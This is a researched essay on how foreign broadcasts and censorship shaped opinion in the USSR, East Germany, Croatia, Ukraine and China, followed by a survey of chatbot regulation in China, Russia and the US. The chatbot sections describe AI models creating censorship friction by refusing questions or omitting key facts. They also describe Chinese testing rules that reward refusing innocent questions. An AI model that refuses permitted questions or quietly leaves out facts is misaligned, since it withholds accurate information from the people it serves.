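The figure of 27% comes from once-secret work by the Institute of Sociology of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which questioned 6,365 people in the late 1970s and early 1980s. One of its researchers presented the data in 2004, and Parta (2007), in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute*, treats the match with the Paris unit's 25.7% as confirmation. The match is less exact than it looks because the institute surveyed only cities, where the Paris unit found more listening. In 1980, the unit found that RL reached about 10% of urban adults a week and 4% of rural ones. Its estimate for cities alone would therefore have been higher than 25.7%, and probably higher than the institute's.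 One possible reason is that people were less willing to tell a Soviet interviewer that they listened.

The institute also found many casual listeners whom the unit had missed. Another 35% of its respondents listened less than once a week, which brought the total to 62%, against the unit's estimate of 34% for the whole of 1980. About 69% of the institute's listeners gave music and entertainment as a reason, compared with about 20% of the travellers. People aged 16 to 24 made up 44% of the Western radio audience in the institute's data, but few people that age were able to travel abroad. The traveller surveys therefore represent people who wanted news better than they represent the whole audience.

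By 1990 Western organisations could commission surveys inside the Soviet Union. Their results were close to the unit's estimates for Western radio as a whole, but less close for RL. In all four of the table's comparisons for RL or RFE/RL, the unit's figure is higher, by between a fifth and a half. Parta suspected that people hid their RL listening from interviewers who had once worked on government surveys, though he had only anecdotes to support this. The unit may also have overestimated its own station's audience, so the size of that audience is less certain than that of Western radio in general. Because fear had faded by 1990, these later surveys can't show that travellers spoke freely in 1975.

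### What jamming did to the audience

The unit's main measure was weekly reach, the share of adults who heard a station at least once in an average week. For most of the 1980s, Western stations together reached about 25% of adults a week, which in 1989 meant over 50 million people. VOA reached about 15% until 1989, when RL overtook it. The BBC reached between 5% and 10%, and Deutsche Welle fell from about 5% to 2% by 1990.

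The Soviet Union stopped jamming Radio Liberty (RL) in November 1988. According to the Hoover Institution study, the station's weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989. The total audience for Western radio grew only slightly, because most of RL's new listeners came from other Western stations. In 1986, when all the main stations were jammed, two-thirds of RL's urban, educated listeners also heard another Western station in the same week, compared with fewer than half in 1989. Under jamming, people often had to settle for whichever station they could make out. RL gained most in Moscow and Leningrad, where the jamming had been heaviest. This suggests that people turned to RL because jamming had ended, and not only because of the excitement of 1989.

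Listeners noticed at once when jamming of VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle resumed in 1980. In a study from the early 1980s, 51% said they tuned in less often than before August 1980, and people also listened for shorter periods. But by 1984 weekly reach was back at its 1980 level. Both findings can be true because weekly reach counts someone who listens for ten minutes on a Sunday the same as someone who listens every evening.

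Comparing daily and weekly figures helps to separate how many people listened from how often they did. In 1980, about 8% of adults heard a Western station on an average day and about 25% in an average week, so the average listener tuned in on about 2.2 days a week (8 × 7 / 25). In 1989, the daily figure was 12% and the weekly figure was again about 25%, which gives about 3.4 days (12 × 7 / 25). The audience was about the same size, but the average listener tuned in about 50% more often.

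Jamming explains only part of that increase. For most of 1980, RL was the only one of the four main stations that the Soviet Union jammed, and in 1989 there was far more news to follow. Still, the surveys are consistent with jamming acting as friction, meaning censorship that makes information slow or tiring to get but not impossible. It reduced how much people heard more than how many people listened at all. A count of weekly listeners is therefore a poor measure of jamming's effect, and a count of weekly users would be an equally poor measure of the effect of slow or unreliable access to a foreign chatbot.

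The largest recorded fall in the audience came between 1985 and 1986, when weekly reach dropped from 25.6% to 18.9%, a loss of roughly 14 million adults. The Soviet Union was already jamming the main stations in 1985 and added no new jamming in 1986, but its own newspapers and television became livelier and less censored under Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness. RL lost less of its audience than the other stations, perhaps because it concentrated on Soviet affairs. Parta suggests that if secret Soviet polls showed the same decline, the leadership may have thought it safe to stop jamming VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle in 1987.

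If so, they misjudged, because the audience returned almost to its earlier size as jamming ended and public debate grew. In a 1987 study, 13% of listeners said glasnost had made them listen more and only 3% said less, though a survey of current listeners leaves out everyone who has stopped listening. Better domestic news seems to have drawn people away at first, but later it gave them arguments and contradictory reports that they wanted a foreign station to help them sort out.

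### Who listened, and who heard it from them

Listeners were mostly educated men in cities. *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* (Parta 2007) reports that in 1989 RL reached 28% of men and 8% of women each week, and 28% of people with at least secondary education compared with 12% of the rest. Jamming was weaker in the countryside, but the clearer signal mattered less than RL's choice to make programmes for an educated urban audience.

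Communist Party members listened about as much as non-members. The unit added the percentage who used Western radio for national news to the percentage who used it for international news, and Parta (2007) gives scores of 59 for members and 61 for non-members. Many members needed accurate information, and some said they listened to know the enemy. Loyalty screening may have hidden some differences between the two groups, because the state had trusted even the non-members in the sample to travel.

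Political views were a much better predictor of listening. In a 1984 study, the unit sorted urban adults into five types using five questions on free speech, dissent, legality, emigration and racial tolerance. It classed 13% as liberals and 12% as hardliners. About 79% of the liberals listened to foreign radio, compared with 40% of the next group, the moderates, and 10% of the hardliners. Liberals made up half of RL's audience but only about a quarter of the audiences of VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle.

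In 1985, 77% of listeners said they wanted the latest news, 70% wanted information they could not get at home, and 39% used Western radio to check what the Soviet media had told them. The unit scored each station's credibility by subtracting the percentage of listeners who found it not credible from the percentage who found it credible. In 1987 the BBC scored 56, Deutsche Welle 45, RL 38 and VOA 33. Listeners were more likely to call the two American stations tendentious.

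News from these stations spread further by word of mouth, even though repeating it was a crime under Soviet law. *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment* (Parta, 2007) reports that about a quarter of urban adults in the late 1970s named Western radio as an important source of national news and 35% as a source of international news. People who used it were also more likely to rely on conversation for information. Party members listened too, but they relied on conversation only about half as much as non-members and seldom discussed the broadcasts.

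Parta concludes that conversation spread the content of the broadcasts well beyond the people who listened to them. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, which does not show how far any particular story spread or how much people changed it in the retelling. People relied less on word of mouth by 1988, when the Soviet press had become more open and they trusted it more.

### Four events and how listeners judged them

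On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. For the first week the Soviet media said only that a foreign plane had violated Soviet airspace, while Western stations reported the shootdown in detail. Moscow then admitted shooting down the plane and called the flight a deliberate American provocation.

The unit sent questions to its interviewers immediately and had 274 answers within two months. Among people who did not listen to Western radio, 80% believed the Soviet version. Among those who did, 18% believed it, more than half believed the Western version, and about 30% did not know which to believe. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but the 62-point gap between listeners and non-listeners is too large to be chance. Hearing a second account had left the undecided listeners unsure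 what to believe rather than replacing one belief with another.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is harder to use as evidence of Western radio's influence. Parta includes it among the events on which Western radio offered an alternative to the official account and so contributed to attitudes at odds with that account. But Western stations had a weekly reach of only 18.9% that year. Even if many more people tuned in during the weeks after the explosion, most of the population probably relied on Soviet reports and word of mouth.

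Opinion about the war in Afghanistan changed slowly. In the early 1980s many travellers showed little interest in the war, and some seemed barely aware of it. The unit interviewed 2,960 people in 1984 and estimated that about a quarter of urban adults approved of Soviet policy there, a quarter disapproved, and half were ambivalent or had no opinion. By early 1988, 37% of its respondents thought the policy had failed, close to the 33% that CBS and *The New York Times* found in a poll of Muscovites. Western radio may have contributed to the change, but so may mounting casualties and the Soviet press, which had begun to write more openly about the war.

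RL also handled the subject badly at first. Listeners, including some who opposed the invasion, thought it sounded satisfied when reporting how many Soviet soldiers had died. A science teacher from Tula, south of Moscow, said that even a murderer's mother pities her son in the courtroom, and that RL was undermining its own efforts. Parta took the complaints to the Russian service in Munich, which kept criticizing the war but began to show sympathy for the dead. Complaints then almost disappeared. The facts about casualties had not been in dispute, but the tone had made people less willing to listen to them.

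Foreign news had the least success on the subject of Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union that the authorities crushed under martial law in December 1981. In interviews before the crackdown, 47% of travellers opposed Solidarity and 26% supported it. In a study the unit published in September 1982, 71% had a negative view of liberalisation in Poland and 15% a positive one. The two studies asked about slightly different things, so the change may be smaller than it appears. RL's listeners were somewhat more favourable to the Polish reforms than listeners to other Western stations, while people who heard no Western radio rejected the reforms almost unanimously.

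Parta attributes this to people feeling threatened. Soviet media presented events in Poland as a danger to the security of the whole bloc, and drew on existing anti-Polish feeling and fear of disorder. An earlier study had found that half of the travellers opposed the right to strike because they associated strikes with anarchy, and only about one in eight supported it. Even an accurate Western report that Polish workers had won the right to strike could therefore alarm listeners. Renewed jamming may also have contributed, since VOA and the BBC had become harder to hear just as Solidarity emerged.

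### Did the broadcasts change minds?

Parta, the unit's former director, argues in *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007) that the stations played a crucial role in helping to "form or reinforce" democratic attitudes. These are very different effects. Parta concedes that correlation does not prove cause, and that before glasnost the broadcasts may have done little more than strengthen the views of the people most likely to tune in, the one urban adult in eight who was already highly critical of the system.

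The airliner figures allow a rough test of this alternative. Suppose that listening had no effect, and that listeners differed from other people only because more of them were liberals. Liberals made up about a third of the audience for foreign radio. If all of them would have rejected the Soviet account anyway, and the other two-thirds had accepted it at the same 80% rate as non-listeners, about 53% of listeners would have believed it, but only 18% did. On these assumptions, the liberals account for 27 points of the 62-point gap between listeners and non-listeners, which leaves more than half unexplained. The calculation probably overstates the broadcasts' effect, since moderates who chose to listen were likely to be more sceptical than moderates who did not. It also combines two separate sets of interviews.

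Another of the unit's surveys gives some support to the idea that listening itself mattered. Between July 1982 and December 1983, interviewers asked 2,983 travellers whether the danger of nuclear war had grown. The share who said yes rose from 47% to 65%, and overall it was 56% among both listeners and non-listeners. Listeners were also about as likely as non-listeners to blame an aggressive Western policy. If they had simply been people who disbelieved whatever Moscow told them, they should have blamed the West less.

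Listeners departed from the official view most sharply over the airliner, where foreign stations had specific facts that the Soviet media were withholding. On the danger of war, where the question was mainly one of blame and fear, they thought much as their neighbours did. Western radio probably did change what many people believed about particular events, but there is much less evidence that it changed their sympathies. The surveys can't be used to measure the size of the effect reliably, because people chose whether to listen. A firmer estimate would have to come from places where geography or a technical accident determined who could listen.

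## Natural experiments on foreign broadcasts and censorship

In the 1980s, 85% to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television. Most people in the Dresden district, in the south-east, could not, because the transmitters were too far away and the terrain blocked the signal. Listener surveys cannot separate the effects of foreign broadcasts from existing differences between people who choose to tune in and people who don't. The Dresden district can help with this problem because few people there had chosen to go without.

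People choose what to listen to, so a broadcast's audience may differ in opinion from everyone else even if the broadcast has no effect. A survey measures this difference and the broadcast's effect combined. A natural experiment compares people who were exposed or unexposed because of an accident of geography or policy, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions on average.

### Dresden and the districts that could watch

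*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. A state research institute conducted the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, when almost nobody expected the regime to fall. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn. In Dresden, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts.

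Viewers were slightly less convinced of Marxism-Leninism than people who never watched, by 0.08 points on a four-point scale, which could easily be chance. But some of them had selected themselves, since about 30% of the Dresden respondents managed to watch at least occasionally. The study therefore compared districts instead of viewers:

effect = (average opinion elsewhere − average opinion in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

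The division is needed because location determined whether people watched for only about 62% of respondents. The rest would have watched, or not watched, wherever they lived. The published estimate for attachment to East Germany is 0.22 points, which implies that people outside Dresden scored about 0.14 points higher on average than people in Dresden (0.22 × 0.62).

Surprisingly, West German television increased support for the East German regime. After adjustment for age, sex, parents' occupations and other traits, it raised agreement by 0.19 to 0.26 points on each of the three main questions, which concerned Marxism-Leninism, attachment to the country and how the state used its power.

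Kern and Hainmueller think the main reason was that television offered an escape from a dull life. It raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. They also considered whether Western reports of crime and unemployment had put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt about 0.17 points less attached to West Germany, but this difference could be due to chance.

The method's two main assumptions are that people in Dresden would have held much the same opinions as people elsewhere if they had had the same television, and that living in Dresden affected opinion only through television. The evidence for both is fairly good. Dresden was unremarkable on 24 social and economic measures, and it had voted much like the other districts in 1946, before television arrived. Few people are likely to have moved away for better reception, since East Germans moved between counties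 only about once every 64 years.

Even so, this compares one district with seven, so anything else peculiar to Dresden would affect the estimate. A 1984 survey helps because it included 167 people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception, and the effect there was again positive. A harder objection is that some of the effect may be resentment, since people in Dresden knew what the rest of the country was watching and complained about missing it. If so, the result doesn't show how East Germans would have felt if nobody had received Western television.

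Applications to emigrate show the same pattern as the survey. In 1988 Dresden had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than any other district in the sample. The rate also varied widely among districts with Western television, from 2.4 to 11.8, so Dresden's high rate is weak evidence on its own. A comparison of 16 counties within the Dresden district provides stronger evidence. From 1985 to 1988, counties with no reception averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents, while those with full or partial reception averaged 2.8.

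The regime seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In the 1960s its youth squads tore down roof antennas that pointed west. By the 1980s residents of Weissenberg, in the south-east, where reception of western television was poor, had put up an illegal satellite dish. Local party officials pleaded with the authorities to leave it alone, reporting that residents were more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The officials had a motive to exaggerate, since they would have had to answer to residents if the dish came down. In August 1988 the Politburo lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

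### Shopping, protest and falsified news

West German television also carried advertisements, which East German television did not until shortly before reunification. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared what people bought after 1990 in areas that had and had not received Western broadcasts. Total spending was about the same, but people who had been able to watch bought more of the kinds of goods that West German television had advertised heavily. By 1998 the difference had disappeared, presumably because everyone had seen the same advertisements and shops for years.

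Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), found that access to West German television did not make protest more likely during the 1989 revolution. They used records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 and adjusted for more than 20 differences between counties. The result held for the weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, when information was scarcest. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, which The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes. These findings are evidence against the common account that West German news spread the protests by showing East Germans that others were already in the streets.

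In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared East German towns with stronger and weaker signals from the American station RIAS. They found no evidence that its broadcasts spread the revolt of June 1953, although most historians credit the station with doing so. They suspect that news of the strikes travelled mainly through people who knew each other.

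These results are evidence against the idea that a broadcast leads its own audience to protest, but weaker evidence that broadcasts had no effect. If someone in Leipzig saw a protest on television and telephoned a cousin in Dresden, both counties got the news, and a comparison between them would miss the effect. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern allowed for protest spreading between neighbouring counties, but no comparison of counties can detect an influence that reached all of them equally.

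Western news did change how East Germans judged their own media that autumn. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, AJPS, 2019) combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media, from weekly surveys, with a daily record of West German news reports. People who could receive West German programmes strongly disapproved when state news suppressed or falsified events those programmes had covered.

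This finding is compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's because the two studies measured different things at different times. Kern and Hainmueller examined attitudes toward the regime during a quiet winter, when Western television was mostly entertainment. Gläßel and Paula examined ratings of the news during a crisis, when viewers could identify specific lies by the state. Similarly, surveys of Soviet travellers found that foreign radio made the most difference when Moscow was withholding specific facts about the Korean airliner.

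### Broadcasts across hostile borders

Serbs and Croats were enemies in the 1990s in a way that West and East Germans were not. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border more than a decade after the war. Serbian public radio was meant to strengthen the national identity of Serbs in Serbia, but its signal also reached Croatia. The researchers visited 139 villages with a portable radio and could hear a Serbian public station in 16 of them.

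In those 16 villages, extreme Croatian nationalist parties' vote share in the 2007 election was 2.3 percentage points higher than the estimated 5.7% without Serbian radio. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" were 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to appear in the village centre. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect, so good reception in itself was probably not the cause.

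To judge how strong the effect was, DellaVigna and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate, the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of the broadcasts:

persuasion rate = (0.0226 × 0.562) ÷ (0.313 × 0.943) = 4.3%

The numerator is the gain in vote share multiplied by turnout, which gives the gain as a share of all eligible voters. The denominator is the extra share of people who listened where reception was good, multiplied by the share not already expected to vote for these parties. The result is 4.3%, or about one extra listener in 23 who switched. This is a rough estimate, because the listening figure comes from a street survey of only 70 people in nine villages. It is also an unusual measure of persuasion, because the listeners moved away from the broadcaster.

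A small experiment supports the explanation. In Vukovar, a town that suffered badly in the war, 80 Croatian students listened to radio recordings and then gave their views of other ethnic groups. Students who heard Serbian public radio mixed in with Croatian stations became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio. A more neutral private Serbian station had a smaller effect, and neither Serbian station changed opinions of Bosnians or Hungarians. Nationalist content therefore had a stronger effect than reminders of the former enemy alone. Few Croats tuned in to Serbian radio for that content. They listened mainly for the non-political programmes, according to the 2014 version of *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*.

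Russian television had the opposite average effect in Ukraine. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border that could receive the Russian signal with neighbouring ones that could not. In the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held after Russia annexed Crimea, reception increased the vote for pro-Russian politicians. Survey data indicated that the broadcasts changed attitudes, not just turnout among existing supporters.

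Russian television persuaded people who had previously leaned towards pro-Russian candidates, but it left others unmoved or turned them further against Russia. The average shift was towards Russia because the border region had many sympathisers. Suppose a broadcast moves sympathisers 10 points towards the sender and opponents 5 points away. In a region where 60% are sympathisers, the average shift is 4 points towards the sender (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). Where only 20% are sympathisers, it is 2 points away (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5). The Croatian villages were an extreme case of an unsympathetic audience, so the two studies are compatible.

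### Access and demand in Beijing

In all of these places, nearly everyone who could receive the foreign station had some reason to tune in. The Chinese internet provides a test of what happens when people get access to foreign news they have not asked for. China blocks many foreign sites, and users reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad.

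Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. This was a true experiment, because the researchers assigned students to groups at random. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* reports 1,800 students, while a Stanford brief, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports 1,400. Some students got only the free access, while others also got four months of encouragement through newsletters about censored news and paid quizzes whose answers were on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

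Students with access alone spent virtually no time on foreign news sites throughout the experiment, according to *媒體審查真的有助於威權統治嗎* (2021), a Chinese blog post that quotes the paper at length. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points, or 25%, more likely to activate the tool. Those figures imply activation rates of about 70% with encouragement and 56% without, so over 40% of the students with access alone never activated the free tool.

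After the quizzes stopped, encouraged students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. Lantern also reports that 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month by the end to keep the service. Their views had changed too. Across all the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile, Lantern reports. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, the students also knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about the economy, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan to leave China.

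Having access is therefore different from wanting to use it. A few months of small payments gave many of the students a lasting habit of reading foreign news, so any dislike they had of it was not fixed. But the encouragement also directed them to one good newspaper and rewarded them for remembering what they read. The experiment shows the effect of guided reading on students in one city, which may be larger than the effect an open internet would have on most people.

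Chen and Yang found that the students who read the news passed some of it on to others, but not much. This is a reason to be cautious about the Soviet surveys, which suggested that news from foreign radio spread through conversation well beyond its listeners. Given the low demand and limited word of mouth, Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

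People who seek out foreign news differ from those who don't, and what they read may make their own government look better. *Information from Abroad*, a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, found that those with pro-Western views and a low opinion of the regime were more inclined to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Yet reading fairly positive articles about foreign countries could improve the opinion of China among people who had chosen them.

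### Friction and the Instagram block

If demand for censored material is usually weak, a censor can rely on friction, which makes the material harder to reach without blocking it completely. Jamming created friction by adding noise to broadcasts. On the internet, it comes from search results that omit pages, sites that require a VPN and posts that disappear. The political scientist Margaret Roberts told the Open Technology Fund that such obstacles have large effects on users. Censors also use flooding, which makes the material a government prefers more plentiful and easier to find. Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that both methods work because users are impatient. Friction works best when nobody notices it, because an obvious block reveals that there is something to hide.

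The theory predicts that friction will fail when people suddenly have a strong reason to overcome it. In September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) tracked what users in China did next, identifying them by the locations attached to their posts. According to Lantern's summary, 53% of active users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, bypassed the block to keep using Instagram. On the first day, the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600%, though from a very small base.

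Blocking a popular site can lead people to sites that were already blocked, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. Suppose a VPN takes 5 units of money and effort, and a user values foreign news at 1 unit and Twitter at 2. Together they are worth only 3, so the user doesn't get a VPN. The user values Instagram at 4, but doesn't need a VPN to reach it until the government blocks it. A VPN is then worth 7, so the user gets one and can also reach Twitter and foreign news with almost no extra money or effort. This differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people want to see it. Instagram lost users after the block, while sites that China had blocked for years gained them.

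About 80% of the first accounts the newcomers followed on Twitter were for entertainment or sport, according to Lantern. But within two days they were discussing Hong Kong about as much as established Chinese users were.

Here entertainment drew people towards political news, whereas in East Germany it seems to have made them more content. Timing may explain the difference. The Instagram users arrived on Twitter when a protest movement was the main news of the week, and they had just lost something they enjoyed. The East Germans surveyed in 1988 had gained something to watch in the evenings, in an uneventful year. But Hobbs and Roberts measured what people read and discussed, not whether they came to support the government less, so it is unclear whether the two results conflict.

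### From broadcasts to chatbots

None of these studies involved a chatbot, and some of their findings apply to AI systems better than others. The distinction between access and demand should apply best. A chatbot mostly answers what its user asks, so a student in Beijing with free access to an American model could use it for homework every day and never learn what it would say about a censored event. Television depended less on demand for news, because people who tuned in for the films also saw the news between them. For users who are already curious, though, a chatbot makes it easier to find information, since they don't need to know which newspaper to look for.

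The gateway effect should carry over only in part. People may want a foreign model for nonpolitical reasons, such as writing code or translating, and a sudden ban might push them to get a VPN, as the Instagram block did. But Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be weak where people can easily replace what they have lost, and Chinese users who need a chatbot can turn to DeepSeek. A ban also doesn't disrupt people's habits if the foreign model was never available to them.

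An AI model can easily create similar friction by refusing to answer. The user then has to try again or go to another service, and impatient people often won't bother. Leaving the main fact out of an answer is even more effective, because it doesn't prompt the user to try again. The backlash that Gläßel and Paula found in East Germany depended on viewers having a second account of the same events. People who use one national system for everything would not have that second account, but those who compare two models might react much as the East German viewers did.

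A system such as Yandex's Alice answers Russian speakers outside Russia as well as inside it. The studies of hostile borders suggest that its slant would persuade sympathisers and repel or fail to move opponents. Unlike Serbian radio, a chatbot can adjust its arguments to each user, so it may repel opponents less. Experiments with AI conversations are better evidence on this than studies of broadcasts.

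Kern and Hainmueller's result might also apply to foreign AI models. A model that makes work and study easier could leave people more satisfied with life under a government that censors the news, but the size and even the direction of the effect would depend on what they used it for. The findings on protest are the least applicable to chatbots, because television showed millions of people the same march on the same evening, while chatbot users have no shared broadcast.

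## How separate the national AI systems are in law and in use

A foreign AI model affects only the people who can reach it, just as West German television could affect East Germans only where their antennas picked it up. Who can reach a model depends on national laws, where companies choose to offer their services, and how much effort users will make to get around both.

### China tests chatbots before launch

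China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They apply based on where the users are, so a foreign company that serves the Chinese public comes under the same rules as a domestic one. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use models without offering them to the public are exempt.

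Services must uphold "core socialist values". They must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or damages the country's image. The rules also ban terrorist propaganda, pornography and "false and harmful information". They make no exception for true answers. An accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 damages the country's image, so a provider has good reason to treat it as forbidden.

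The phrase "core socialist values" is too vague to build a filter from, but technical standards give more detail. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed by a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes their requirements. A provider must submit 2,000 test questions that cover the main risks, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

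A refusal counts as an acceptable response, so a company that is unsure about a question is safer if its model declines to answer. To limit this, the standards allow a model to refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. But according to CEIAS, the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. If a company chooses questions about recipes and train timetables, its model can pass easily and still refuse an innocent question about the history of Tibet.

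Providers must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch a service to the public. The register held 611 services in November 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of that year. By 31 October 2026, the register held 1,245 (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). Registrations rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

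The register makes Chinese users' options look more varied than they are, since every service on it has to meet the same content rules. A further 955 apps are on local registers because they only pass users' questions to a model that is already registered. The regulator tells these apps to display the model's name and registration number, so a careful user can find out which model is answering.

Foreign companies can enter this system if they accept its terms, including Chinese content rules. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in November that the registration of "Apple Intelligence", the AI features on Apple's devices, now covered tablets and laptops.

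### Russia has a law but few of the rules it needs

President Putin signed Russia's first law on AI models on 26 July 2026, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September. The provisions most relevant to what models tell people do not take effect until 1 March 2027, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a guide by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group. The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Kuteynikov and Popovets note in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026) that it may also cover foreign models available to users in Russia.

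The law creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national". For either status, Russian citizens or public bodies must control the developer, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole training process. A national model may use foreign open-source components as long as a Russian developer controls its essential characteristics.

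A developer can operate without either status, but the statuses bring state support and perhaps a protected market, because the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions government information systems as an example. The government can't use this power until March 2027. Even then, models already in use in the affected areas can stay until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia.

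Izvestia (2026) reported on 22 June that the final version of Russia's AI bill had dropped a ban on foreign models and left businesses free to choose, so older accounts of a ban are out of date. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, confirm that the law doesn't prohibit foreign models, but they point to an indirect obstacle. Russian law requires companies to first collect Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, so a firm that enters customer details into a foreign chatbot may break the law even though the chatbot is legal.

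The test of values exists only as a draft. TV Rain (2026), an independent Russian channel, found it on the government's website for proposed regulations on 30 November. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would do the testing at public expense. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to it. The institute would then ask the model test questions and compare its replies with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges.

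A model that passes would still need several approvals. Under a related draft described by Sostav (2026), a Russian trade publication, the digital ministry would check the application and send it to the security agencies, and a government commission would make the final decision. The ministry would list approved models in a public register.

The draft says the test questions should be updated and published no more than once a year. Developers could then train their models on the published questions, and a model might give the approved answers to those but answer similar questions differently. The results also depend heavily on the reference answers. The presidential decree that lists traditional values includes patriotism and historical memory, which are too vague to settle what a model should say about Bucha, but criminal law is more specific. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the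 opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army, because he had discussed the Bucha killings in a livestream. A model that describes the killings accurately could fail if the testers treat that as the legal standard.

The government has also not set penalties for breaking the law, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, thinks the law will mainly entrench Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber. Moscow also wants to export its state-controlled model of AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

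### The American order covers government purchases

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also concerns model output, but it applies to the models that federal agencies buy. Under it, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The first principle requires factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second rules out models whose developers have deliberately built in partisan judgments, and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

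The order doesn't regulate what a company's public chatbot may say or require it to pass a test before release. Its influence on the public is indirect. Keeping two versions of a model costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts may give everyone the version it built for the government. The order also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral, and an administration could use that discretion to favour its own views. A company that doesn't want federal business can ignore the order, whereas a Chinese company can't launch a public chatbot without registering it.

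### Who keeps foreign services out

American companies impose many of the restrictions that keep their chatbots out of rival states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all omit mainland China and Russia from the lists of places where they offer their chatbots. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking developers in China who had been connecting their software to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

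China's internet filters also block ChatGPT, so users in Shanghai face both Chinese and American restrictions, while users in Moscow face mainly American ones. Radio Liberty added transmitters to get past Soviet jamming, whereas OpenAI checks users' locations and blocks those in Russia. The reasons include sanctions, security and the fear that competitors will copy the models, but the effect on Russian users is much like that of jamming. To use ChatGPT, they need a VPN and often a foreign phone number or bank card.

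Other governments have restricted Chinese apps. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months that year. Australia and Taiwan told government bodies not to use DeepSeek, and several American states banned it from official devices. The authorities mostly cited privacy and data security, and said much less about the accuracy of DeepSeek's answers.

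These measures don't cover copies of DeepSeek's weights, which people can run on their computers or use through an American company's service. People can therefore use a Chinese model where the Chinese company can't operate.

### Russian models on Chinese foundations

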